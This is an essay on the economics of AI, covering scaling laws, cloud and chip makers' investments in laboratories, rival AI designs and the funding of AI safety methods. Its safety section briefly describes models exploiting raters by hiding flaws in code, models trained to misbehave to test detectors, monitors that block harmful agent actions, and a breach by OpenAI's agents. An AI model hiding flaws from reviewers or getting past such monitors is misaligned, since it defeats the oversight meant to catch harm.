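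OpenAI also had some success forecasting abilities. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, it predicted how often GPT-4 would solve many of the problems in a programming test, but it left out the 15 hardest problems and overestimated performance on the easiest group. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that on some tasks performance starts to improve only once a model's loss falls below a certain level. Developers can find that level only after some model has passed it.

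Ganguli and colleagues argued that scaling laws "de-risk" investment, since a company can spend a predictable amount for a relatively predictable return. Their argument is convincing for the loss but much less so for profit. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and earns a reasonable return. At the same price of compute, the next 11% cut in the loss costs $1 billion, and the one after that $10 billion. To earn the same rate of return, the company needs ten times the profit at each step, and scaling laws don't predict whether customers will pay enough to provide it.

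Publishing the scaling laws also helped competitors. Ganguli and colleagues list models of GPT-3's scale from companies in the United States, Britain, China, South Korea and Israel. Most of them appeared a year or so after GPT-3. When several firms can buy the same improvement, customers may get most of the benefit through lower prices.

### Microsoft, Anthropic and the cloud deals

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. It needed far more compute than donors would pay for, so in 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, with a cap on their returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and OpenAI agreed to run its work on Microsoft's cloud.

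Microsoft invested in OpenAI six months before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling law, so the publication cannot explain the investment, though OpenAI may have shown Microsoft early results. An internal email released in a US antitrust case suggests another motive. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told its chief executive that the company was several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning. Fear of a rival had also helped Halaby win Kennedy's support for a supersonic airliner.

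Anthropic was even more directly a bet on scaling. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, and five of the ten people who wrote the 2020 scaling paper, including Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, worked there by the time Ganguli and colleagues published. In 2023 Anthropic told potential investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch, according to a pitch document obtained by the news site TechCrunch. The scaling laws do not imply this kind of lock-in, and the company making the claim needed money quickly.

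| Date | Investment | Amount | Link to computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft in OpenAI | $1 billion | OpenAI uses Microsoft's cloud |
| May 2021 | Private investors in Anthropic | $124 million | None |
| April 2022 | FTX and others in Anthropic | $580 million | None |
| January 2023 | Microsoft in OpenAI | About $10 billion, as reported | Microsoft remains the cloud supplier |
| September 2023 | Amazon in Anthropic | Up to $4 billion | Anthropic uses Amazon's cloud and chips |
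| October 2023 | Google in Anthropic | Up to $2 billion | Anthropic also uses Google's cloud |
| October 2024 | Venture funds, Microsoft, Nvidia and others in OpenAI | $6.6 billion | Some investors are suppliers |
| November 2024 | Amazon in Anthropic | Another $4 billion | Anthropic trains on Amazon's chips |

The cloud companies could pay more than other investors because much of the money came back to them. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a laboratory, which spends $800 million of it on the company's cloud services. If supplying those services costs $400 million, the company has spent only $600 million for a stake that would cost an outsider $1 billion. It also reports $800 million of extra sales. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that such partnerships required the AI companies to spend a large share of the investment on their partner's cloud.

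These deals filled the kind of funding gap that had ruined many clean-energy start-ups. They probably also favoured architectures that need a lot of compute, because a laboratory that needed very little would have been a worse customer, and so a less attractive investment, for a company that sells computing.

Early investors could also profit before anyone knew whether the laboratories would become profitable. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and in 2024 its administrators sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion, more than twice what FTX had paid.

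### What the sceptics predicted

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in March 2022 that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, was "hitting a wall". He wrote that scaling laws measured word prediction, not understanding, and that reliable AI would need symbolic rules as well as networks. Another worry was that developers would run out of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens, over 150 times as many as Chinchilla used.

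Marcus's article appeared a year before GPT-4, which scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored in about the bottom 10%. GPT-4 also did well on a reasoning task where larger models had previously done worse than small ones. In late 2024, news reports suggested that making models larger was producing smaller gains than the laboratories had hoped. By then OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its performance improved with more compute for reasoning as well as for training. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and later models have gone well beyond that.

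The predicted stall in progress did not happen. Marcus was partly right that predicting text alone would not be enough, and many systems now use ordinary software for calculation and search. But neural networks remained the main part of these systems, and most of the improvement came from training them in new ways with more compute.

The financial doubts were harder to answer. In June 2024 David Cahn of Sequoia Capital, which had invested in OpenAI, estimated how much revenue AI needed to justify its hardware. He took Nvidia's expected yearly sales of data centre chips, about $150 billion, and doubled the figure to cover buildings, power and other equipment. He doubled it again because the companies renting the computers would want a profit margin of about 50%. This came to $600 billion a year, several times any plausible estimate of AI revenue at the time. OpenAI reportedly expected about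 $3.7 billion of revenue in 2024 and a loss of around $5 billion. That October, its investors valued it at $157 billion.

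## Rival AI designs and their investors, 2025 to 2026

Several prominent researchers left Google, Meta and OpenAI between 2024 and early 2026, arguing that AI needed something beyond larger language models. Investors gave some of them $1 billion or more before they had a product. Part of the money came from the companies that were spending the most on language models, or from those selling them chips.

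### The sums side by side

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the 2026 capital spending forecasts of the four largest American cloud and internet companies. Capital spending is what a company pays for buildings, chips and other long-lasting assets. The table compares these forecasts with the money raised by five start-ups.

| Company | Amount | What the sum measures |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Capital spending in 2026 |
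| Alphabet, Google's parent | $195–205 billion | Capital spending in 2026 |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Capital spending in 2026 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Capital spending in 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | $7 billion | Raised from 2024 to mid-2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | First round, April 2026 |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | First round, March 2026 |
| World Labs | $1 billion | Latest round, February 2026 |
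| Adaption Labs | $50 million | First round, February 2026 |

The four big companies plan $720–740 billion of capital spending, about 72 times the $10.2 billion raised by the start-ups. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because capital spending also pays for warehouses, ordinary cloud services and data centres that the start-ups rent. The start-ups' money pays for salaries and rented computing, and has to last several years. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a higher estimate of capital spending, near $800 billion, that includes finance leases and customers' prepayments.

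A fairer comparison uses money raised on both sides. Radical Ventures, a venture firm, counts nearly $400 billion for the established laboratories and $15 billion for new ones pursuing general intelligence. The firm has invested in World Labs, so it has an interest in making the newcomers look important. Some of the $15 billion also went to companies that build language models, so the rival designs' share of the total is below 4%. Everything except large tokamaks received 12% of the 1995 American fusion budget.

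But $15 billion is about as much as private investors have ever put into fusion. Most of the rival designs have enough money for a serious test, if their founders and the sceptics can agree on what it should be.

### Models of the physical world

AMI Labs is the Paris company of Yann LeCun, who helped revive neural networks in the 2000s and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before it was three months old. LeCun calls language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), and wants to build world models, which predict how an environment will change, especially after a particular action.

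In LeCun's design, one network turns a moment of video into a list of numbers that summarises it. A second network takes that list, and sometimes a proposed action, and predicts the list for a later moment. Training rewards predictions that match the summary of what really happened. Because the system never has to predict every pixel, it can ignore details such as the movement of leaves. It can plan by predicting the results of many possible actions and choosing the actions whose results come closest to the goal. Designers have to prevent the first network from giving every scene the same summary, which would make prediction easy but useless.

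LeCun told the Singapore Economic Development Board that such systems would be safer and more controllable than language models, and that AMI's prototypes can already detect when a video shows something impossible, such as a ball turning into a cube. This ability is sensible to test, but AMI set the test itself, and competitors did not have to take it under the same rules. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May supported the training method mathematically but also found that current models remain brittle.

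World Labs, founded by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, is closer to selling something. Its product, Marble, makes 3D worlds from text, images or video. Li divides world models into renderers, which make convincing pictures; simulators, which get the physics right; and planners, which choose what a robot should do. According to the Associated Press' *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026), Li thinks renderers are the closest to commercial use but can't teach robots much.

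Supporters of world models argue that text does not contain enough information about the physical world. Martial Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, points out that picking up a coffee mug involves geometry, movement and contact, and hopes that world models will lead to useful robots faster and more cheaply. If an hour of practice cost $50 with a real robot and 50 cents in a simulator, a company could afford 100 times as much practice in the simulator, but it would gain little if simulated mugs slid differently from real ones.

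If a robot using a model from AMI or World Labs learned an unfamiliar job in an unfamiliar kitchen from a few hours of practice, and a robot controlled by a language model needed far longer, that would be strong evidence for the AMI or World Labs design. If language models that also train on video did equally well, investors would have little reason to fund a separate design.

### Learning by trial and error

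David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. His London start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in Europe's largest first round, at a valuation of $5 billion. Radical Ventures summarises the case for this approach as follows: language models recombine what people already know, while systems that learn from experience can discover something new.

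The cost depends on the price of each attempt. Suppose an untrained system has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem each time it tries. At a hundredth of a cent per attempt in a simulator, success will cost about $100 on average. If each attempt is a $100 laboratory experiment, success will cost about $100 million. Training on human text might raise the chance to one in a thousand, which would cut the laboratory bill to $100,000. Human text is therefore most valuable where experiments are expensive, and Silver's approach looks most promising in games, mathematics and anything else that computers can simulate accurately.

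The case for Ineffable would be stronger if a system that had learned mainly from experience made a discovery in chemistry or physics that a language model could not match with the same compute. It would weaken if the company's systems succeeded only where somebody had already written down exact rules.

### Models that keep learning

Developers normally fix a language model's weights when training ends, so the model does not learn from its users unless developers train it again. Training on new material can also overwrite what the model knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, started Oak Lab in 2026 to build systems that learn continuously. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence and that forgetting is "totally curable".

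Oak Lab, which makes the boldest cost claim of these companies, aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). That is roughly what a human brain uses, while a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can draw 700 watts. Running at 20 watts for a year would take 175 kilowatt-hours, or less than $20 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. But the 20-watt figure is a target, so investors cannot yet use it to estimate what such a system would cost to build.

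Adaption Labs has a more modest plan. Its co-founder Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, wants to adapt a model to each customer without changing its main weights. The system might choose from a set of small add-on models, each trained for one kind of task, or change how it picks words from the main model's list of likely ones. Kahn (2026) writes in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* that the usual alternative, retraining a model on a customer's examples, can cost millions of dollars.

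Suppose retraining costs $1 million and Adaption's method adds one cent of computing to every answer. The method is then cheaper than retraining for up to 100 million answers. A customer could find out which system is better in a few months by running both on the same work and comparing their accuracy and total cost. Of the five start-ups, Adaption has raised the least money, and its method would cost the least to test.

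### A laboratory that keeps its method secret

Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and was OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. It has no product or revenue, and investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes Sutskever's view that models generalise much worse than people and that AI is returning from an age of scaling to an age of research.

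In July 2026 Nvidia announced an investment in Sutskever's company, SSI, that would let SSI increase its compute tenfold in a year. SSI said its research was now "worth scaling", according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Sutskever had argued that more compute would not be enough with the existing method, but he had never argued against using more. Neither company published the size of the investment, but 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026) cites press reports of $5 billion.

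NVIDIA (2026) says it invested after getting rare access to the research, so it may have good evidence that nobody else can check. Other investors have to rely on Sutskever's reputation, and the most optimistic of them set the price. One investor expected a first model in August 2026, but there were no reports of a release by early December. A model that learned a new skill from a handful of examples, when other models need thousands, would support Sutskever's claim.

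### What the proofs of autumn 2026 settled

In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

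These results contradict the claim that systems built on language models can only recombine existing knowledge. They also weaken a criticism from Metis Reasoning, a new London laboratory, whose co-founder said in October that the models' arguments "basically can't be trusted" (Constantin 2026, *Metis Reasoning*). Nobody needs to trust a model's argument if a computer can check it. The criticism still applies to medicine, law and most of everyday life, where computers can't check the arguments.

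The proofs partly support Silver's view as well. Modern reasoning models learn first from text and then by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Mathematics suits that method because each attempt takes little compute. The proofs are evidence that reinforcement learning can lead to discoveries, but also that a language model is a good starting point.

The proofs provide little evidence about LeCun's or Sutton's objections, because writing a proof does not require a system to handle a coffee mug or to remember next month what it learned today. They also do not refute Hooker's claim that larger models bring diminishing returns, because better training and more computing when answering could account for much of the progress. Investors who thought language models would soon stop improving were wrong, but the proofs do not show whether a different design would do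 some jobs more cheaply.

### Cheaper language models

Cheaper language models have unsettled investors more than any new design has. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, and its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, because a small part of the network selects which of many specialised groups of parameters process it. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a reasoning model based on V3, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

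DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Its report stated that this left out earlier research and experiments. The training run used 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $60 million to buy at roughly $30,000 each. Many people compared the $5.6 million with American companies' total spending on data centres, a mistake similar to comparing the cost of a bare reactor with that of a complete power station.

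The figure still showed that a competitor could get close to the leading models with much less compute than investors had assumed. Even so, Fitzgerald found that the four big companies spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Cheaper models may have encouraged customers to use more AI, or the companies may have wanted better models than their rivals had.

Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, shows how hard it is to compare prices. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. If each attempt costs $1 with Ergo and $10 with Opus, Ergo is cheaper overall only when a failure costs the customer less than $45 to find and fix. Ergo suits work that a computer can check automatically, while a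 bank might sensibly pay more for a model to work on its payment system.

Price cuts like these also threaten the start-ups. Adaption Labs, for example, promises lower costs than today's models, but the price it has to beat may fall before its product is ready.

### Why chip makers invest in their customers

Nvidia has invested in Safe Superintelligence, AMI Labs and World Labs, as well as in companies that build language models. In September 2025 it announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems (NVIDIA, 2025). It later invested in Thinking Machines Lab, which was founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer and will install Nvidia systems drawing at least a gigawatt. Radical Ventures counts Nvidia as the most active strategic investor in new AI laboratories, ahead of any venture firm.

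Part of the reason is that the money returns to Nvidia through sales, as it did for the cloud companies that invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. In this arrangement, called circular financing, a supplier pays for its customer's purchases. Nvidia keeps the profit on the chips it sells, so its shares in a customer cost it less than they would cost an outside investor.

Nvidia gets no discount on a laboratory's shares if chips are scarce. If it invests $5 billion in a laboratory that spends all of it on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could have sold those chips to somebody else, the shares cost it the full $5 billion. Radical Ventures says laboratories now lack guaranteed computing capacity more than money, so Nvidia's discount is probably smaller than its profit on the chips suggests.

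Nvidia has other motives for investing that apply even in a shortage. Safe Superintelligence had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), so the deal moved an important customer to Nvidia. Nvidia may also learn early what kind of chip a new design will need. And if language models fall behind, Nvidia will already be supplying their replacements.

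Cloud companies have similar reasons. Ineffable wants to replace the kind of model Google sells, but it rents Nvidia chips from Google (Adshead, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, 2026). Amazon joined the investment arms of Nvidia and its competitor AMD in a €267 million round for Odyssey, another company that builds world models (The Irish Times, *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*, 2026).

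When a laboratory buys from a supplier that has invested in it, the supplier risks mistaking its own money for demand. If the laboratory fails, the supplier loses both its investment and a customer.

### Borrowing and the Bank of England's warning

Until recently the big technology companies could pay for data centres out of their profits. They now also borrow, issue shares and sign long agreements with data centre builders, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). The advertising and online shopping businesses that fund much of this spending were growing more slowly.

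The capital charge from the power-plant example gives a rough idea of what the spending has to earn. If the $730 billion planned for 2026 bought equipment that lasted five years, and investors wanted a 10% return, the equipment would need to bring in about $193 billion a year beyond its running costs. If it lasted ten years, the figure would be $119 billion. A second year of spending at the same rate would double these amounts. Revenue is growing quickly, and sales of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rose 48% in a year to $33.2 billion a quarter. But those sales include a lot of ordinary computing, and part of the money has to cover running costs.

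Share prices fell sharply in October. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links the fall partly to fears about spending by five large companies, which could reach $828 billion in 2026.

In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year.

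Circular deals can spread losses through several companies. If a laboratory cannot raise its next funding round and stops paying for computing, its cloud supplier loses revenue and has to write down its shares in the laboratory. The supplier then orders fewer chips, and the owner of a half-built data centre may be unable to repay its lenders. The Bank did not predict a crash. Large profitable companies can absorb losses that would ruin a start-up, but builders and lenders further down the chain have less protection.

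### Many bets or one?

Parallel funding protects a funder only if the projects fail for different reasons. Many firms are building AI models, but most of the leading laboratories train similar networks on similar text.

Suppose four laboratories are building language models, and there is a 20% chance that such models have a flaw that would make all four fail. If there is no such flaw, each laboratory has an independent 50% chance of success. The overall chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. Adding a fifth similar laboratory raises it to 77.5%. Adding a different design that does not share the flaw raises it to 80%, even if that design has only a 20% chance of working. The different design is the better addition whenever the chance of a shared flaw is above about 9%.

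Some evidence suggests that the models share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Mistakes on test questions are much less serious than a flaw that would ruin the whole approach, but they suggest that a second company's model is a poor check on the first.

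The firms do experiment separately in some areas. Each tries its own training methods, and DeepSeek found savings that its competitors could copy. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and DeepSeek already runs some of its service on Huawei chips. If one laboratory makes a bad decision, customers can go to another.

But every firm depends on customers paying enough for AI to cover the cost of the data centres. Adding a sixth or seventh laboratory does not reduce that risk, and neither do most of the rival designs, because they need the same chips and their makers sell to many of the same customers. Oak Lab might be an exception. If Sutton can make a capable system run on 20 watts, AI would become much cheaper for customers, and the companies that borrowed to build data centres would have a serious problem.

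## Which approaches to AI safety got money, 2015 to 2026

Safety research is meant to make AI systems do what people intend, or to find out whether they do. Its methods compete for money much as reactor designs did. Their backers make claims about how much money or compute a method will need, or how much less useful it will make a model, and these claims are as hard to check in advance as those made for reactors.

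AI safety was a tiny field in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a charity, gave 37 projects about $7 million, most of it donated by Elon Musk. By 2026 governments, foundations, venture funds and AI companies were paying for very different methods.

### Training on human feedback

To train a model on human feedback, developers ask people to compare two answers and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict people's choices:

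chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores three points higher should win 95%. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers with high scores.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them motivated by safety, published an early version in 2017. That year Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that gives away the money of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years.

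OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022. The extra training took about 60 petaflop-days, under 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3 originally. People preferred the answers of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The feedback-trained models did worse on some standard language tests, but OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with nearly the same method later that year.

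The 2% figure excludes the raters' wages and the earlier research. Still, few cost claims in this history were so cheap to test, and customers wanted the result.

The method depends on people judging the answers correctly. If a model writes a program with a hidden flaw and the rater misses it, the training rewards the flaw. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that the method would not work for systems much smarter than people, because people would not be able to supervise them. The method's low cost so far is therefore a poor guide to the cost of making much stronger models safe.

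### Reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability research tries to find out what a network is doing by looking inside it. In one common method, researchers record the activity of the network's units while it processes text, then train another network to describe that activity as a combination of a few patterns from a very long list. They can often label a pattern, such as "errors in computer code", by looking at the text that sets it off. They check the label by turning the pattern up or down and watching whether the original network's behaviour changes.

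In 2024 Anthropic found millions of such patterns in one of its models, but said that finding all of them with the same technique would take far more compute than training the model had. A probe is a small program that looks for one thing in the model's activity, such as signs that a user is asking about weapons. It needs much less compute and adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but it finds only what its developers chose to look for.

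Interpretability research doesn't reduce a model's performance as long as researchers only study the model without changing it. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have all funded their own teams, and venture funds have backed Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in 2024 that raised $7 million in its first year. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors in the next round. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

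### Mathematical guarantees

Some researchers want proof that an AI system will stay within set limits. ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, committed £59 million to this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

A guarantee requires somebody to write an exact model of the part of the world the AI acts in, and an exact statement of which outcomes are unacceptable. The AI then has to prove, in a form that a simple program can check, that its plan avoids those outcomes or keeps their probability below some limit. For an electricity grid, the model would cover generators, lines and demand, and the unacceptable outcomes would include blackouts.

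Proofs about software used to take a great deal of work. An Australian team needed roughly twenty person-years to verify seL4, an operating-system core of about 9,000 lines. AI systems can now write very long checked proofs, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis, so proving software correct probably takes far less work than it did. Writing the statement to prove is still hard, because nobody has an exact definition of an assistant that harms no one, whereas the Riemann hypothesis fits on one line.

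Guarantees therefore look practical for grids, chips and some software, but much less so for a general assistant. They may also reduce performance, because a system that can act only on proven plans must reject good plans it cannot prove.

### AI without goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio, who helped revive neural networks, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build what it calls Scientist AI. Today's AI companies mostly build agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions. LawZero argues that a system can understand the world without preferring one outcome to another. Scientist AI would answer questions with probabilities and leave actions to others.

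LawZero's system could still make other companies' agents safer. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action is harmful and block the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025).

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a person spends $2 of time checking each blocked action.

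| Threshold | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Checking cost per day | Cost per harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 100 | $218 | About $24 |
| High | 5 | 10 | $30 | $6 |

The high threshold costs less per harm prevented but lets five harmful actions through instead of one. A company whose agents book restaurants might accept that, but a hospital probably would not. The guard also needs compute. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring added about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

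LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical framework for the claim that such a predictor is safe. A trained network may match the mathematical description only roughly, so it still needs to be tested.

LawZero began with nearly $30 million from donors including the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy (Waters, 2025, *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months. A Gates Foundation grant took the total past $35 million.

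In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to 300 million Canadian dollars, a little over US$200 million (LawZero, 2026). The money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and computing in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Canada's AI minister also presented the funding as a way to strengthen the country's AI industry. France had supported Concorde partly for a similar reason. LawZero, which chose to be a non-profit to protect itself from market and government pressure, will now depend mostly on two governments.

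### AI that does safety research

In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated safety researcher about as good as a human one, then run a great many copies of it. The company would train this researcher with other AI systems helping to judge its work, search it for bad behaviour and suspicious internal patterns, and finally train some models to misbehave deliberately to see whether the tests caught them.

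The method is attractive because compute is easier to buy than experts are to hire, but its weak point is checking the results. If 100 AI systems each produce one result a day, and a person needs a day to check each result, the laboratory needs 100 people to keep up. It can employ fewer only if it trusts AI systems to do some of the checking, and the research was supposed to establish whether to trust them. The method should be cheapest where a result is easy to verify, such as a demonstration that a safeguard fails.

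### The promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

In May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned its remaining members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised 20%. It had a much smaller share of an ordinary budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Leike wrote publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Most of Kahn's sources thought the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then lost influence, but one said it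 had existed from the start.

The sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but Leike's public account agrees with theirs, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

One of the sources also said nobody had explained how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. The AEC's unwritten $500,000 rule was similarly ambiguous.

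The base mattered even more. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year in July 2023 and that its supply tripled every year.

| Year | Compute available | Safety share at 20 units a year | Safety share at 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Safety would get 2% of OpenAI's compute over the four years on the generous reading of the promise and 0.5% on the other, but many people took the promise to mean 20%.

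In a 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the promise. OpenAI replied that it was keeping the promise, which it said had always covered safety work across the company, not one team. The original announcement gives this some support, because it says that many teams would contribute. But it also says the compute was for aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people), and it calls Superalignment OpenAI's main bet. The four years run from July 2023 to July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise as literally worded, but outsiders will not be able to tell whether it did without an agreed way of counting the compute.

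### What each method received

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, started in 2023 as a task force with £100 million. In 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research with partners including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Coefficient Giving granted $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling potentially untrustworthy AI systems and that investigated a breach by OpenAI's agents.

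| Method | Main cost | Main funders | Known sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Raters and a little compute | AI companies | No separate figure |
| Interpretability | Compute and specialists | AI companies, venture funds | $207 million for Goodfire |
| Mathematical guarantees | Exact descriptions of the world and of harm | ARIA | £59 million |
| AI without goals | A new kind of model | Donors, Canada and Germany | Over $35 million, then up to C$300 million, for LawZero |
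| AI safety researchers | Compute and checking | AI companies | OpenAI's 20% promise |
| Testing and control | Access to strong models | UK government, Coefficient Giving | £115 million and $36 million |

The outside sums total roughly $700 million. The EA Crux Project, a wiki whose figures may be out of date, also lists about $336 million that Moskovitz and Tuna have given to AI safety and more than $150 million from Tallinn. Allowing for grants counted more than once, outsiders have given a little over $1 billion in a decade. The four largest cloud and internet companies planned to spend more than 700 times as much on buildings and equipment in 2026 alone.

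That comparison makes safety spending look smaller than it is, because it leaves out what AI companies themselves spend on safety and because much of their spending on buildings has nothing to do with developing AI.

### What share goes to safety

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that companies report how they divide their compute. It estimated that safety work used 6% of AI research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

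The 6% is a share of research and development compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. If those chips were half of Anthropic's total, safety would account for 3% of the whole. The figure covers one week at one company, and that company decides what counts as safety. Whether it counts feedback training as safety could change the figure a good deal.

A company that spent $10 billion a year on research compute and put 6% of that into safety would spend $600 million a year on safety, more than half of what outside funders seem to have given in a decade. AI companies are therefore probably the largest and least visible funders of safety research.

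Headcounts and paper counts give different impressions. Olson (March 2026) made a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Safety's share of papers at the three main machine-learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although that count relied on a language model to sort papers by title and abstract. Paper counts are also a poor guide to money, since a paper that needed one graphics card counts as much as one that needed thousands.

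Using an economic model, Charles Jones suggests that the United States should spend at least 1% of its national income, about $300 billion a year, on reducing AI risk (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He does not claim to know the exact figure, only that it is far above current spending. Such estimates depend on the chance of a catastrophe and on how much spending would lower it, and experts disagree deeply about both.

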